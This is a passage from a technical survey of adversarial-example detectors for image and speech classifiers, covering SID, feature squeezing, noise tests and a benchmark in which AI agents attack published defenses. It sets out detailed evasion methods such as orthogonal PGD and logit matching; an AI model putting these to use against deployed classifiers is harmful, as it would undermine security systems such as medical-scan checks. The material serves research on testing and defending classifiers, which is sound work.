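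Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, make changes to speech that re-synthesis is more likely to preserve. They perturb a network's internal description of the recording, then convert the result back into sound with a vocoder, a network that generates speech. They optimized the attack on Whisper-small, OpenAI's recognizer, without accounting for any defense. After WaveGuard's processing, the word error rate was 57.0%, compared with 6.8% for clean speech and 15.5% for PGD. People transcribing the altered recordings made errors in only 5.5% of words.

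A stronger conventional attack reached 55.4%, so the new method was not essential to that result. Liao and colleagues also used WaveGuard only to clean the audio, and they counted any wrong transcript as a success. Their figures don't show how often the transcripts before and after processing would have agreed, which is what the detector checks. Neither 2026 study aimed an attack at that comparison, so the evidence on how hard it is to evade re-synthesis still comes from Hussain and colleagues' own attack on DeepSpeech.

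## Comparing an image with its transformed version, and attacks that satisfy two goals in turn

Feature squeezing and WaveGuard both run a single model on an input and on a transformed copy of it. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2021) instead trained a second classifier for the transformed copy. In their sensitivity inconsistency detector (SID), the second classifier has the same structure as the original plus an extra first layer, which applies a wavelet transform to the image, weights the resulting components and adds them up.

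A wavelet transform separates coarse content from fine detail. For two neighboring pixels with values 0.40 and 0.46, the simplest version records their average, 0.43, and half their difference, 0.03. An attacker who raises the first pixel by 0.03 and lowers the second by 0.03 leaves the average unchanged but removes the detail. A classifier that gives detail more or less weight than the original network does will probably respond differently to this change.

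Tian and colleagues expected adversarial examples to lie near strongly curved parts of the decision boundary, and clean images away from them. The second classifier's boundary curves in different places, so the two networks should classify clean images the same way and adversarial ones differently. A simpler reason to expect different results on adversarial images is that a static attack computes its perturbation for the first network, and such a perturbation often fails on a separately trained one. Neither reason applies to an attacker who has the parameters of both networks and can attack them together.

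### A trained detector instead of one score

Feature squeezing reduces the differences between two probability vectors to one score, whereas SID keeps them separate. If the first classifier gives class i the probability fᵢ(x) and the second gives it f′ᵢ(x), the detector receives the vector

S(x) = ( f₁(x) − f′₁(x), …, f_K(x) − f′_K(x) )

where K is the number of classes. A small trained network turns this vector into a decision. Here are two invented images that the first classifier labels as dogs:

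| Image | Cat | Dog | Ship | Sum of absolute differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.70 |
| B | 0 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.70 |

A fixed threshold on the sum gives the same result for both images, but a trained detector can learn that clean dog pictures often lose some probability to the cat class and rarely to the ship class, and so flag only image B.

Unlike feature squeezing, SID has to learn from adversarial examples, which is a drawback because it may learn patterns specific to the attacks its designers used. It also gives an attacker usable gradients, because the wavelet transform is linear and the rest of the system consists of neural networks.

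The reported results were strong, especially for small perturbations. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) report that the lowest AUC against any single attack in the original evaluation was 0.95. Tian and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and used a single weight to combine the goals of fooling the classifier and evading the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues report that this attack succeeded at most 9% of the time in the original evaluation, with an L∞ budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255).

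### The problem of weighting two losses

An informed attacker usually minimizes a sum of two losses:

L(x′) + λ · D(x′)

Here L(x′) is low when the classifier gives x′ the attacker's target label, D(x′) is low when the detector classifies x′ as clean, and λ sets their relative importance.

PGD needs no such weight against a classifier with no detector, because clipping keeps the perturbation within the allowed size and every step can go towards changing the label. Clipping cannot also ensure that a detector accepts the image, because the accepted images do not form a simple shape such as a cube around the original. The attacker therefore has to search for an image that both changes the label and passes the detector, and again needs a weight to balance the two goals.

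If λ is too small, the search produces images that the classifier mislabels but the detector flags. If λ is too large, it produces images that the detector scores as very clean but the classifier still labels correctly. In both cases the attack uses part of its budget to overshoot one goal while missing the other. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste.

The attacker has to find a suitable λ by trial and error. Because both losses are curved, a value that works at the start of the search may be wrong near the end, and in the worst case no constant value works throughout. Extra terms, as in Yu and colleagues' four-term loss, make the weights harder to balance. A designer who tests a detector only with a weighted loss may therefore think the detector is strong when the attack failed because of a poor weight.

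### Working on one goal at a time

Bryniarski and colleagues removed the weight altogether. Their first attack, selective PGD, looks at the current label before every step:

- If the classifier does not yet give the target label, the attack follows the gradient of L and ignores the detector.
- If it does, the attack follows the gradient of D and ignores the classifier.

The attack never takes a step to increase the classifier's confidence in a label that is already wrong. It also does not matter if one gradient is a thousand times larger than the other, because the attack never adds them together. Once an image meets both goals, the rule keeps lowering D, which helps the image pass a stricter threshold.

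Selective PGD can get stuck alternating between its two goals because their gradients often point in nearly opposite directions. A step that changes the label then raises the detector's score, and the next step lowers the score but restores the label.

The second attack, orthogonal PGD, chooses between the goals in the same way but first removes the part of the step that would affect the other goal. While the label is not yet the target, the direction is

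u = ∇L − ( ∇L·∇D / ‖∇D‖² ) ∇D

and once the label is the target, it is

u = ∇D − ( ∇D·∇L / ‖∇L‖² ) ∇L

The subtracted term is the projection of the current goal's gradient onto the other goal's gradient, so u is at right angles to the other goal's gradient. The attack then moves the image by −αu, where α is the step size, and clips the result to the budget.

The formula printed in the paper reverses the projection, and *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) repeats the error. As printed, the formula would only change the length of the selective step, but the accompanying text makes clear that Bryniarski and colleagues meant the version above.

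Take an image with only two pixels, where ∇L = (3, 1) and ∇D = (−1, 1), and suppose the label is not yet the target. The product ∇L·∇D is −3 + 1 = −2, and ‖∇D‖² is 2, so

u = (3, 1) − (−2/2) · (−1, 1) = (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2)

With α = 0.1, the attack lowers both pixels by 0.2. The next table compares this step with the alternatives. The changes in L and D are first-order estimates, found by multiplying each pixel's change by the matching gradient component.

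| Attack | Change to the pixels | Change in L | Change in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, λ = 0.1 | (−0.29, −0.11) | −0.98 | +0.18 |
| Weighted, λ = 5 | (+0.20, −0.60) | 0 | −0.80 |
| Selective | (−0.30, −0.10) | −1.00 | +0.20 |
| Orthogonal | (−0.20, −0.20) | −0.80 | 0 |

With λ = 5, the step only improves the detector's score and brings the label no closer to changing. The selective step makes the most progress toward changing the label but worsens the detector's score. The orthogonal step makes a fifth less progress than the selective step and doesn't change the score.

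A weighted attack with λ = 1 would take the same step here. Orthogonal PGD in effect computes a new weight, −∇L·∇D/‖∇D‖², at each step, so the attacker does not have to guess one value for the whole search.

The protection is only approximate because the gradients describe the losses close to the current image. A long step or clipping can still interfere with the other goal. If the two gradients are exactly opposed, nothing remains after the projection and the attack stalls. If they point in similar directions, the projection removes movement that would have helped with both goals.

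### Results against SID

Bryniarski and colleagues used Tian and colleagues' code and trained models. For each image they picked a wrong label at random as the target, which is harder than accepting any wrong label. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave that label and the detector did not flag the image. These are the success rates:

| Attack | Budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 0.01, 50% false positives | Budget 8/255, 5% false positives | Budget 8/255, 50% false positives |
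|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | at most 9% | | | |
| Selective PGD | 91.1% | 49.1% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Orthogonal PGD | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |

At a false positive rate of 50%, the threshold equals the median score of clean images, so those columns are informative even though such a detector would be useless in practice. With a budget of 8/255, 98.4% of the orthogonal attacks produced images that SID scored as more normal than the median clean image, so changing the threshold could not have made the detector effective.

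The two attacks did almost equally well at the 5% setting. The projection mattered most when the budget was small and the threshold strict.

Bryniarski and colleagues also broke three other defenses. The honeypot defense plants weaknesses in the classifier to trap attackers, Dense Layer Analysis trains a detector on the classifier's hidden layers, and the third defense uses statistics of neighboring pixels to detect attacks. On Dense Layer Analysis, the order of the two attacks was reversed, with selective PGD succeeding 83% of the time and orthogonal PGD 37.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.01 and 5% false positives. A designer who tests a detector with only one of these attacks can therefore badly overestimate its robustness.

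A successful attack proves that an evading image exists within the budget, but a failed one doesn't prove that there is none. On SID, 6.9% of the orthogonal attacks failed at the smaller budget and the 5% setting. Those images may have had no evading version with the chosen label, or the search may have missed it. Orthogonal PGD is a better optimizer, but it doesn't show whether every detector has evading inputs within a given budget. Bryniarski and colleagues discourage applying it blindly, since a different defense may need a different attack.

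### Newer detectors under the same attack

Yun and colleagues tested their own detector, RLT, with orthogonal PGD. One part of RLT reconstructs the values in the classifier's hidden layers from the last of those layers, and treats large, uneven errors as suspicious. The other part learns a few mild image transformations that leave predictions on clean images stable. It then applies them to a new image and checks whether the prediction changes unusually much relative to the change in the hidden-layer values.

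Their measure is the share of attacks that fail, among images the classifier labeled correctly beforehand. An attack fails if the label stays correct or the detector flags the image. The table includes BEYOND, a detector from 2024 that compares an image with many altered copies using a large separate network:

| Detector | Budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 0.01, 50% false positives | Budget 8/255, 5% false positives | Budget 8/255, 50% false positives |
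|---|---|---|---|---|
| SID | 6.9% | 23.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 98.8% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| RLT | 75.4% | 99.6% | 33.7% | 80.8% |

The SID figures are exactly 100% minus Bryniarski and colleagues' success rates, so Yun and colleagues seem to have copied them from that paper. The rows may therefore not be strictly comparable. Still, both newer detectors resisted attacks much better than SID at the smaller budget. At 8/255 and 5% false positives, about two-thirds of the attacks on RLT succeeded.

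A plain weighted loss was more effective than orthogonal PGD. Yun and colleagues tried weights of λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, using BPDA where necessary. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, only 20.7% to 23.4% of these attacks failed. At every threshold, the attack worked best on average with λ = 1. They report no larger weight, so one slightly above 1 may make the attack stronger.

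They also measured how far the two goals conflict. On 1,000 successful PGD examples, the median cosine of the angle θ between the gradient for changing the label and the gradient for lowering the reconstruction score was −0.762. An orthogonal step keeps 1 − cos²θ of the first-order progress. At the median this is about 42%, compared with 80% in the two-pixel example, so the conflict slows the attack but doesn't stop it.

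When Yun and colleagues paired RLT with an adversarially trained classifier, at least 93.3% of the weighted attacks failed at 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate. This is their most promising result, but it comes from tests with the same three weights.

Other recent detectors have not been tested against orthogonal PGD. In *AEGIS*, Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) combine a trained image discriminator with measurements of how predictions change under flips, blurring and similar alterations. They report an AUC of 92.1% on standard attacks and list adaptive attacks among the remaining risks.

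*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) compares the classifier's probabilities for an ImageNet photograph with those for a mirrored and a slightly cropped copy, and combines this comparison with two other scores. Averaged over ten static attacks, the full detector's AUC was between 62% and 72% on four networks, the best average of the 16 methods compared. The comparison with the copies was a weak signal by itself. Against static C&W examples, it reached only 51.6% and 50.4% on the two transformer networks, barely better than chance.

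Gursoy and Mansard then attacked TriScore with a weighted loss, using a range of weights and a budget of 4/255. The attack changed the label of at least 99.7% of images, and 85% to 99% evaded the detector at a false positive rate of 5%. They state that TriScore does not withstand an attacker who knows about it. They suggest that randomizing the rule that combines the scores, or making it non-differentiable, might help by denying attackers a clean gradient. However, attackers can already use EOT to get around randomization and BPDA to get around non-differentiability.

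## What an attacker needs to know and to spend

Most of the attacks that defeated these detectors assume an attacker who has the classifier's parameters and knows how the detector works. Real attackers may only be able to send images to an online service, may not know that anything checks those images, or may lack the time and skill to design an attack for one particular detector. In that case, a detector that fails in the laboratory could still stop most attacks in practice. This is the strongest remaining argument for noise and squeezing tests, and researchers have tested parts of it.

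### Hiding the detector's parameters

In the 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner also tried to evade five of them without their parameters. For most of these tests they split the training images in half, gave one half to the defender and the other to the attacker, and let the attacker train a copy of the defense. They then attacked the copy and checked whether the resulting images got past the original. These are the results on MNIST:

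| Detector | Success rate | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 5.1 |
| Classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples | 98% | 5.3 |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | 84%, or 98% with more distortion | 28% more for the higher rate |
| Density estimate | Same as the white-box attack | 3.81 |
| Dropout | 90%, or 98% with more distortion | 3.68, or 4.23 for the higher rate |

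A fifth detector, a separate network that looks at the image itself, gave the same results as the extra class. Against the density estimate, the attacker had only 5% of the training images and the defender had the other 95%. (Carlini and Wagner give MNIST as the dataset for the inner-layer detector too, although they describe it as a defense for CIFAR-10 only, so this may be a slip.)

Without a detector, hiding the network's parameters raised the distortion an attacker needed from 2.05 to 5.1. With dropout, hiding them raised it only from 3.68 to 4.23. Dropout and secrecy seem to protect against the same thing, so a defender who already uses one gains little by adding the other.

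Fooling the hidden dropout network took less distortion than fooling the hidden network with no detector, probably because an attack on dropout already has to work on many sub-networks.

Carlini and Wagner did not run this test on the mean blur, which has no trained parameters to hide. Bit-depth reduction and median smoothing have only a few plausible settings, and an attacker can try them all. The log-odds test keeps its thresholds and the averages for each pair of classes private, but Tramèr and colleagues mostly evaded it without them, because plain logit matching uses only the classifier and one clean image. An attacker who has the classifier therefore doesn't need most of the detector's private details.

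### Guessing which detector is in use

A defender could also keep the type of detector secret. He and colleagues measured how much a wrong guess costs the attacker, using three detectors on CIFAR-10. One is a network trained to recognize adversarial images, one is a network that reads the classifier's inner layers, and one is Feinman and colleagues' density estimate. He and colleagues made adversarial examples against each detector and counted how many also fooled the others:

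| Examples made against | Fooled the image network | Fooled the inner-layer network | Fooled the density estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density estimate | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The two highest rates are weak evidence of transfer, because the density estimate barely works on CIFAR-10 even against static attacks. About half the examples transferred between the two trained networks. An attacker who prepared for the density estimate but faced one of the networks would fail about four times in five.

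But the attacker doesn't need to know which of the three detectors the defender has installed, because one image can evade them all. He et al. combined the detectors into one, which flags an image if any of the three does, and attacked it with the extra-class construction. The attack always succeeded, and the distortion rose only from 0.11 for the undefended classifier to 0.18. Spread evenly over the image, a distortion of 0.18 would change each pixel value by less than one step out of 255.

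The experiment shows that an attacker can prepare for several possible detectors with little difficulty. However, the attacker had the parameters of all three detectors, and none of them adds noise or simplifies the image.

### Hiding the classifier as well

Many companies offer image and speech recognition as online services without publishing the models. An attacker must then train a substitute for the classifier itself, attack the substitute, and hope that the resulting examples also fool the original. *Beware the Black-Box* covers nine defenses, including the log-odds test, under these conditions on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

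The weaker attacker in these experiments has the whole training set but cannot query the defense. The stronger one has between 1% and 100% of the training images and can query the defense for labels. This attacker trains a small network on those labels, uses the network's gradients to create new images, and queries the defense again. There are four rounds, and each after the first uses twice as many images as the one before, so an attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images ends up with 400,000 labelled images, and one who starts with 1% ends up with 4,000.

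The table shows the share of attacks that failed, either because the classifier gave the right label or because the detector flagged the image. The attack is similar to PGD but carries momentum over from earlier steps. It was the strongest of the six attacks against the undefended networks.

| Attacker's resources | CIFAR-10, no detector | CIFAR-10, log-odds test | Fashion-MNIST, no detector | Fashion-MNIST, log-odds test |
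|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images, no queries | 38.4% | 61.7% | 35.1% | 36.6% |
| 1% of images, with queries | 79.3% | 89.7% | 47.5% | 54.0% |
| 25%, with queries | 59.7% | 75.8% | 13.5% | 16.0% |
| 50%, with queries | 42.6% | 61.1% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| 75%, with queries | 39.2% | 58.8% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| All images, with queries | 25.9% | 57.8% | 11.1% | 13.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector helped at every level, partly because the attacker threw away every flagged image and so had less data for training the substitute. But a lack of data hurt the attacker far more than the detector did. With 1% of the images, about four in five attacks on CIFAR-10 failed even without a detector.

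The gains look smaller once false positives are counted. With the log-odds test in place, accuracy on clean images fell from 92.8% to 71.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.6% to 75.5% on Fashion-MNIST, so the detector wrongly flagged about 23% and 19% of the clean images the classifier had got right. Flagging the same shares of images at random would have raised the figures in the last row to about 43% on CIFAR-10 and 28% on Fashion-MNIST. The test did better on CIFAR-10, at 57.8%, but much worse on Fashion-MNIST, at 13.5%.

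The thresholds also seem wrong. With the rebuilt detector, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was only 0.3% at a nominal false positive rate of 1% but 99.3% at a nominal rate of 80%, even though a higher false positive rate should lower accuracy. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how Roth and colleagues' published detector would do against the same attackers.

It is also a fairly mild test. *Beware the Black-Box* calls the attack with queries adaptive because the substitute is trained on the defense's answers, but the attack does not account for the noise test. Nobody ran logit matching on the substitute or used the flagged images to train a substitute for the detector. The study also left out attacks that search by queries alone, on the grounds that a little random noise often disrupts them.

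Buffer Zones, a different detector that resembles feature squeezing, had the best result in the comparison. It sends each image through several classifiers, each with its own secret transformation of the input, and flags the image if they disagree. Against the attacker with all the images and queries, its largest version stopped 92.6% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 92.0% on Fashion-MNIST. It reduced clean accuracy by 17.1 and 15.8 percentage points, but flagging that many images at random would have stopped far fewer attacks.

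This result is the strongest evidence that comparing predictions across transformations can work when the model stays hidden. However, three of the four researchers who ran the comparison had also designed Buffer Zones, and their attacker trained only one substitute network rather than several with different transformations. The secret transformations are also awkward to replace if they leak, because each classifier has to be retrained with its new one.

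### Secrecy pushes attackers away from the boundary

Noise tests work best on adversarial examples that barely cross the decision boundary, and an attacker who cannot see the model has good reason to push examples further past it. On CIFAR-10, *Beware the Black-Box* found that C&W examples computed on a substitute model almost never fooled the target, and 98.6% of the untargeted ones failed even without a detector. Perturbations as small as C&W's fit one network too closely to work on another.

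*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes a defense that tries to recover the correct label of an adversarial example by attacking it again until its label changes. This works if the nearest decision boundary is the one the original attack crossed. The paper reports stable results across many attacks, but names black-box examples that lie far from the boundary as a remaining difficulty.

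*Attack as Defense* estimates the smallest perturbation that would change an image's label, and this distance varies widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 0.385 for clean images, 0.0005 for C&W examples, and 0.274 for FGSM examples. By this measure, FGSM, the crudest attack, produced images nearly as stable as clean ones. Hiding the model can therefore make a noise test less effective on the attacks that succeed, even though it reduces their number.

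### When the attacker does not know about the detector

An attacker who doesn't know about the detector will run a static attack, and most of the high detection rates in this field come from tests against static attacks. But a static attack can also evade a detector unintentionally. Sharma and Chen got past feature squeezing by attacking the classifier alone with a larger margin, and an attacker who wants an image to survive printing, compression or a change of model would also want a larger margin.

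An attacker who doesn't know about the detector may also learn of it if the service rejects flagged images. Accepting the images and quietly alerting staff reveals less, but staff then have to review all the alerts, including the false ones.

### A 2026 detector for medical images

New detectors are still designed as if the attacker will ignore them. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) proposes a detector to protect hospitals against altered scans, such as one changed to make the model classify a malignant tumor as benign. The detector runs the model on a scan, adds weak Gaussian noise and runs it again. It repeats this eight times, takes the median, and flags the scan if the prediction has changed too much. The suggested threshold is twice the standard deviation of the change for clean scans.

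The researchers used three public collections of medical images, comprising 5,856 chest X-rays of children, 3,200 photographs of the retina and 7,023 brain MRI images. For each collection, they adapted three networks pretrained on ImageNet to classify images as healthy or diseased. Accuracy ranged from 89% to 99%. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool. The first three had perturbation limits between 0.001 and 0.01, the largest being about 2.6 steps out of 255.

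With noise of standard deviation 0.03, the detector caught 94.8% of adversarial scans on average, with a false positive rate of 3.0%. Detection rates ranged from 81.7% for FGSM on retinal photographs to 99.8% for DeepFool on brain images.

Two design choices favour the detector. Every iterative attack stopped as soon as the label changed, so its examples lay just past the decision boundary, where noise is most likely to undo them. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also left out scans that the model misclassified before any attack. Those scans also tend to lie near the boundary, so a hospital would probably see a false alarm rate above 3.0%. The researchers also excluded attacks that failed to change the label, which is reasonable because a failed attack does no harm.

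They did not test an attacker who knew about the noise. They argue that noise destroys information and that it is hard to make an attack that resists it, and they list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths. But EOT is designed to make such attacks, and attacks that average over random draws had already defeated dropout in 2017 and the log-odds test in 2020.

An attacker might not even need EOT here. The network produces one logit z, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability. Like softmax, the sigmoid barely responds to changes in a large logit. Here are two invented attacks, where a positive logit means the wrong label:

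| Attack | Logit before noise | Logit after noise | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when the label changes | 0.2 | −2 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Continues past the boundary | 10 | 4 | 0.99995 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Noise lowers the logit much more in the second case, but the detector measures only the probability, which barely changes. It is an open question whether an attack can reach such a large logit within these small budgets. A single experiment could answer it by running PGD past the point where the label changes.

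Secrecy would not help much in this experiment, because anyone can download the same pretrained networks and images. A network that a hospital trained on its own private scans would be harder to copy.

### Making the attack expensive

*DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) also uses noise, but tests it against a much better-informed attacker. The method tries to classify adversarial images correctly rather than detect them. It freezes an adversarially trained network and inserts small trainable units that learn to cope with noise in the input. After training, it also smooths each noisy image with an edge-preserving filter. The attacker knows every parameter, the filter and the noise distribution, and lacks only the random draws. The attacks use EOT through the whole system.

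On CIFAR-10, the smaller of Ye and colleagues' two networks classified 82.3% of clean images correctly, and 76.1% under AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The adversarially trained network they started from had 47.0% accuracy under attack. When they added noise to that network without the new units, its accuracy under attack fell to 39.0%.

They found that after training, the gradients for different noise draws pointed in almost unrelated directions. EOT, which averages the gradient over many draws, therefore needs a lot of computation. If V is the variance of the gradient across draws and μ is its average, the mean squared error of an estimate from K draws is V/K. If ‖μ‖² is a hundredth of V, the attacker needs 1,000 draws at every step to reduce the error to a tenth of ‖μ‖².

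An attack that needs a lot of computation is still possible, however, and one that uses too few draws will make the defense look stronger than it is. Without the filter, the accuracy of Ye and colleagues' network kept falling as they gave the attack more draws. With the filter, it held up better over the range they tried. Tramèr and colleagues needed 20,000 noisy copies per step to break the network with the jumping logits, so a convincing test of this defense may need a very large number of draws.

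### Automating the tailored attack

The expertise needed to design an attack is harder to obtain than the computing time. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen of the defenses they studied and each attack needed careful tuning. If that were still true, a defender with an unusual detector could hope that nobody would do the work needed to break it.

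Within a year, Yao, Bielik and colleagues had automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). Their tool searches through combinations of known techniques, such as using BPDA and EOT, removing layers that hinder the attack, and choosing among loss functions. They compared it with AutoAttack, which applies the same four attacks to every defense, on 24 defenses. The tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples on ten of them, and did about as well or slightly better on the rest.

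The tool's search includes logit matching as a loss function, so it can assemble the main ingredients of the attack that reduced the log-odds test's detection rate to zero, without anyone working out why that attack succeeds. The tool automates the trial and error, but Yao and colleagues thought people still had to invent new techniques.

AI agents can in principle do both. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark in which an agent receives a defense's paper and code and has to produce images that defeat the defense. They started with more than 600,000 papers and ended with 51 working implementations of defenses from 46 of them. Most of the other code they tried no longer ran. They added 24 defenses from a self-study course, which are published methods rewritten to be easy to analyse.

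An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the defenses in their original research code. The agent that did best on the research code broke 21% of those defenses and 54% of the exercises. Giving the models a paper that explained how to break the defense did not help much. The exercises use the same kinds of defense, so the main obstacle seems to have been messy code.

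These results date from March 2025. Agents have become far better at working with large, messy programs since then, so 21% is best read as a lower limit on what they can do now. The task also suits agents because they can check their progress by measuring how often the defended model is wrong.

Breaking one more defense is a modest job, even for people. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers no longer consider it worth publishing by itself, and that papers on attacks usually break eight or more defenses at once. The first person to develop an attack also does most of the work. Yao and colleagues have published their tool, and Bryniarski and colleagues' orthogonal PGD needs little more than a gradient from the classifier and one from the detector. Someone who wants to evade a published detector today can often start from an existing attack.

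## Why these statistics can be copied, and what a working detector would imply

Seven of the detectors described so far failed in much the same way. Their test conditions differed, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Detector | What it measures | Trait of standard attacks it relied on | Change that defeated it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Disagreement among random sub-networks | C&W stops at the decision boundary | Fool many sub-networks at once | 95% detected | 2% detected |
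| Mean blur | Whether the label survives blurring | Perturbations are rougher than photographs | Treat the blur as the network's first layer | 80% corrected | No extra distortion needed |
| Feature squeezing | Change in the probabilities after removing detail | C&W leaves a narrow margin | Demand a wider margin | At least 98% detected | 0% detected |
| Log-odds test | Average drift of the logits under noise | PGD is overconfident, and C&W stops at the boundary | Copy a clean image's logits, with and without noise | 99.1% detected | 0% detected |
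| Yu and colleagues' two opposed tests | Stability under noise, and steps to another class | Attacks stop too close to the boundary or too far past it | Search for a stopping point in between | 89.6% detected | 0% detected |
| Temporal dependency | Agreement between partial and full transcripts | The attack computes its perturbation for the whole recording | Attack the opening parts as well | AUC of 0.94 | 0% detected |
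| SID | Difference between two classifiers' outputs | The attack computes its perturbation for one classifier | Work on the label and the detector in turn | AUC of at least 0.95 | 0% detected |

Carlini and Wagner defeated the first two, Sharma and Chen the third, Tramèr and colleagues the next three and Bryniarski and colleagues the last.

Every trait in the third column comes from the attack algorithm, either from where it stops or from which part of the defense it doesn't account for. An adversarial example only needs a small change that produces a wrong label, so an attacker can remove any of these traits and still have an adversarial example.

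Hosseini and colleagues say these detectors fail because they rely on properties that are not "tied" to classification. A network can label images accurately whether or not its logits respond to noise in a particular way, so training does nothing to make that response hard to imitate. Tramèr and colleagues note that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust. A designer can therefore always achieve a high detection rate on a fixed list of attacks.

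The detectors differed more in how much distortion an attacker needed to evade them. Evading the mean blur took no extra distortion, and evading temporal dependency took about 12% more. The attacks on the log-odds test and on Yu and colleagues' detector stayed within the original distortion budgets. On CIFAR-10, evading the early version of feature squeezing took nearly three times the usual distortion, and evading dropout took about five times. WaveGuard's Mel inversion for speech was the most resistant, at 30 times, though part of that may reflect a poor search for adversarial examples.

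The detectors also differed in how hard the attack was to optimize. The first adaptive attacks on dropout, the log-odds test, Yu and colleagues' detector and temporal dependency all left many adversarial examples detectable. Tramèr and colleagues later succeeded against the last three with well-known techniques. They found that the first attacks on these three had unsuitable objectives, and that a higher loss did not reliably mean a stronger attack.

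### The cost of copying in a linear model

A linear model with invented numbers illustrates when an attacker can copy a statistic with little extra perturbation. Suppose that an image's label changes once the image has moved a distance p along a direction u, and that the detector's statistic looks normal once the image has moved a distance q along a direction v. Both u and v are unit vectors, and ρ = u·v is the cosine of the angle between them. The attacker wants the shortest perturbation δ with u·δ = p and v·δ = q.

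The shortest solution combines the two directions, δ = au + bv. The two conditions become

a + ρb = p and ρa + b = q

which give

a = (p − ρq) / (1 − ρ²) and b = (q − ρp) / (1 − ρ²)

The squared length of δ is ap + bq, so

‖δ‖² = (p² + q² − 2ρpq) / (1 − ρ²)

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the attacker needs a distance of 0.20 when there is no detector. With one, the distance depends on ρ:

| ρ | Distance needed |
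|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.22 |
| −0.5 | 0.31 |
| −0.9 | 0.67 |
| −0.99 | 2.12 |

At ρ = 0.5, changing the label also restores the statistic. At ρ = 0, the two tasks don't interfere, and the attacker needs a perturbation 12% larger than for changing the label alone. At ρ = −0.9, each movement undoes most of the other, so the attacker has to move about 1.5 along each direction to make net progress of 0.2 on the label and 0.1 on the statistic. At ρ = −1, no perturbation could both change the label and restore the statistic.

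A statistic with no connection to the decision will usually have ρ close to 0. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine with magnitude about 0.02. Adding more unrelated statistics doesn't help much either. If k of them are perpendicular to u and to one another, and each needs a movement of q, the distance is √(p² + kq²). Ten such statistics raise the distance from 0.20 to 0.37. This is consistent with He and colleagues needing only a little extra distortion to evade three trained detectors at once.

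Some detectors do conflict with the classifier. Yun and colleagues' detector had a median cosine of −0.762. With the same p and q, that gives a distance of 0.44, a little over twice the distance without a detector.

The model assumes that u and v are fixed. Real networks are nonlinear, so u and v change as the image changes, and an attacker may find a path along which they conflict less. The model also assumes that the attacker knows both directions. When a detector has no useful gradient, an attack can fail even though copying the statistic would take very little distortion.

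### A detector with a closer tie to the decision

According to the model, a designer should look for a statistic that the attacker can restore only by undoing the change of label. Yin, Kolouri and Rohde tried something close to this in a 2020 defense, one of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. They used a separate detector for each class and adversarially trained it to give low scores to perturbed images of other classes. When an attacker raises a detector's score without any limit on the perturbation, the image becomes a recognizable picture of that detector's class, so the score seems to depend on what the picture shows.

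Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defense to withstand their attacks. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, they reduced the robust accuracy of one version from 30% to 11% and that of the other from 55% to 37%. More PGD steps and random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The second version thus kept some real robustness, but less than ordinary adversarial training gives a classifier without a detector.

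### Turning a detector into a classifier

Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (ICML 2022) proves that anyone with a robust detector could also build a robust classifier that never rejects an input, although that classifier might take far too long to run.

Call a classifier with a detector robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

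- It accepts x and gives it the correct label y.
- It either flags or correctly labels every image within ε of x.

Its robust accuracy is the share of clean images on which both conditions hold. A false alarm on a clean image counts as a failure, so a detector that flags everything scores zero.

The new classifier first runs the detector on the image it receives, x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns its label. If the detector flags x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

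Suppose that the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The new classifier gives the correct label for these reasons:

1. If the detector accepts x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If the detector flags x̂, the search will find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.
3. Any accepted image x′ that the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x. By the triangle inequality, x′ is within ε of x, so its label must also be y.

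Every accepted image in the region has the same label, so the classifier doesn't need to recover the original image. The classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is therefore at least as high as the detector's at ε.

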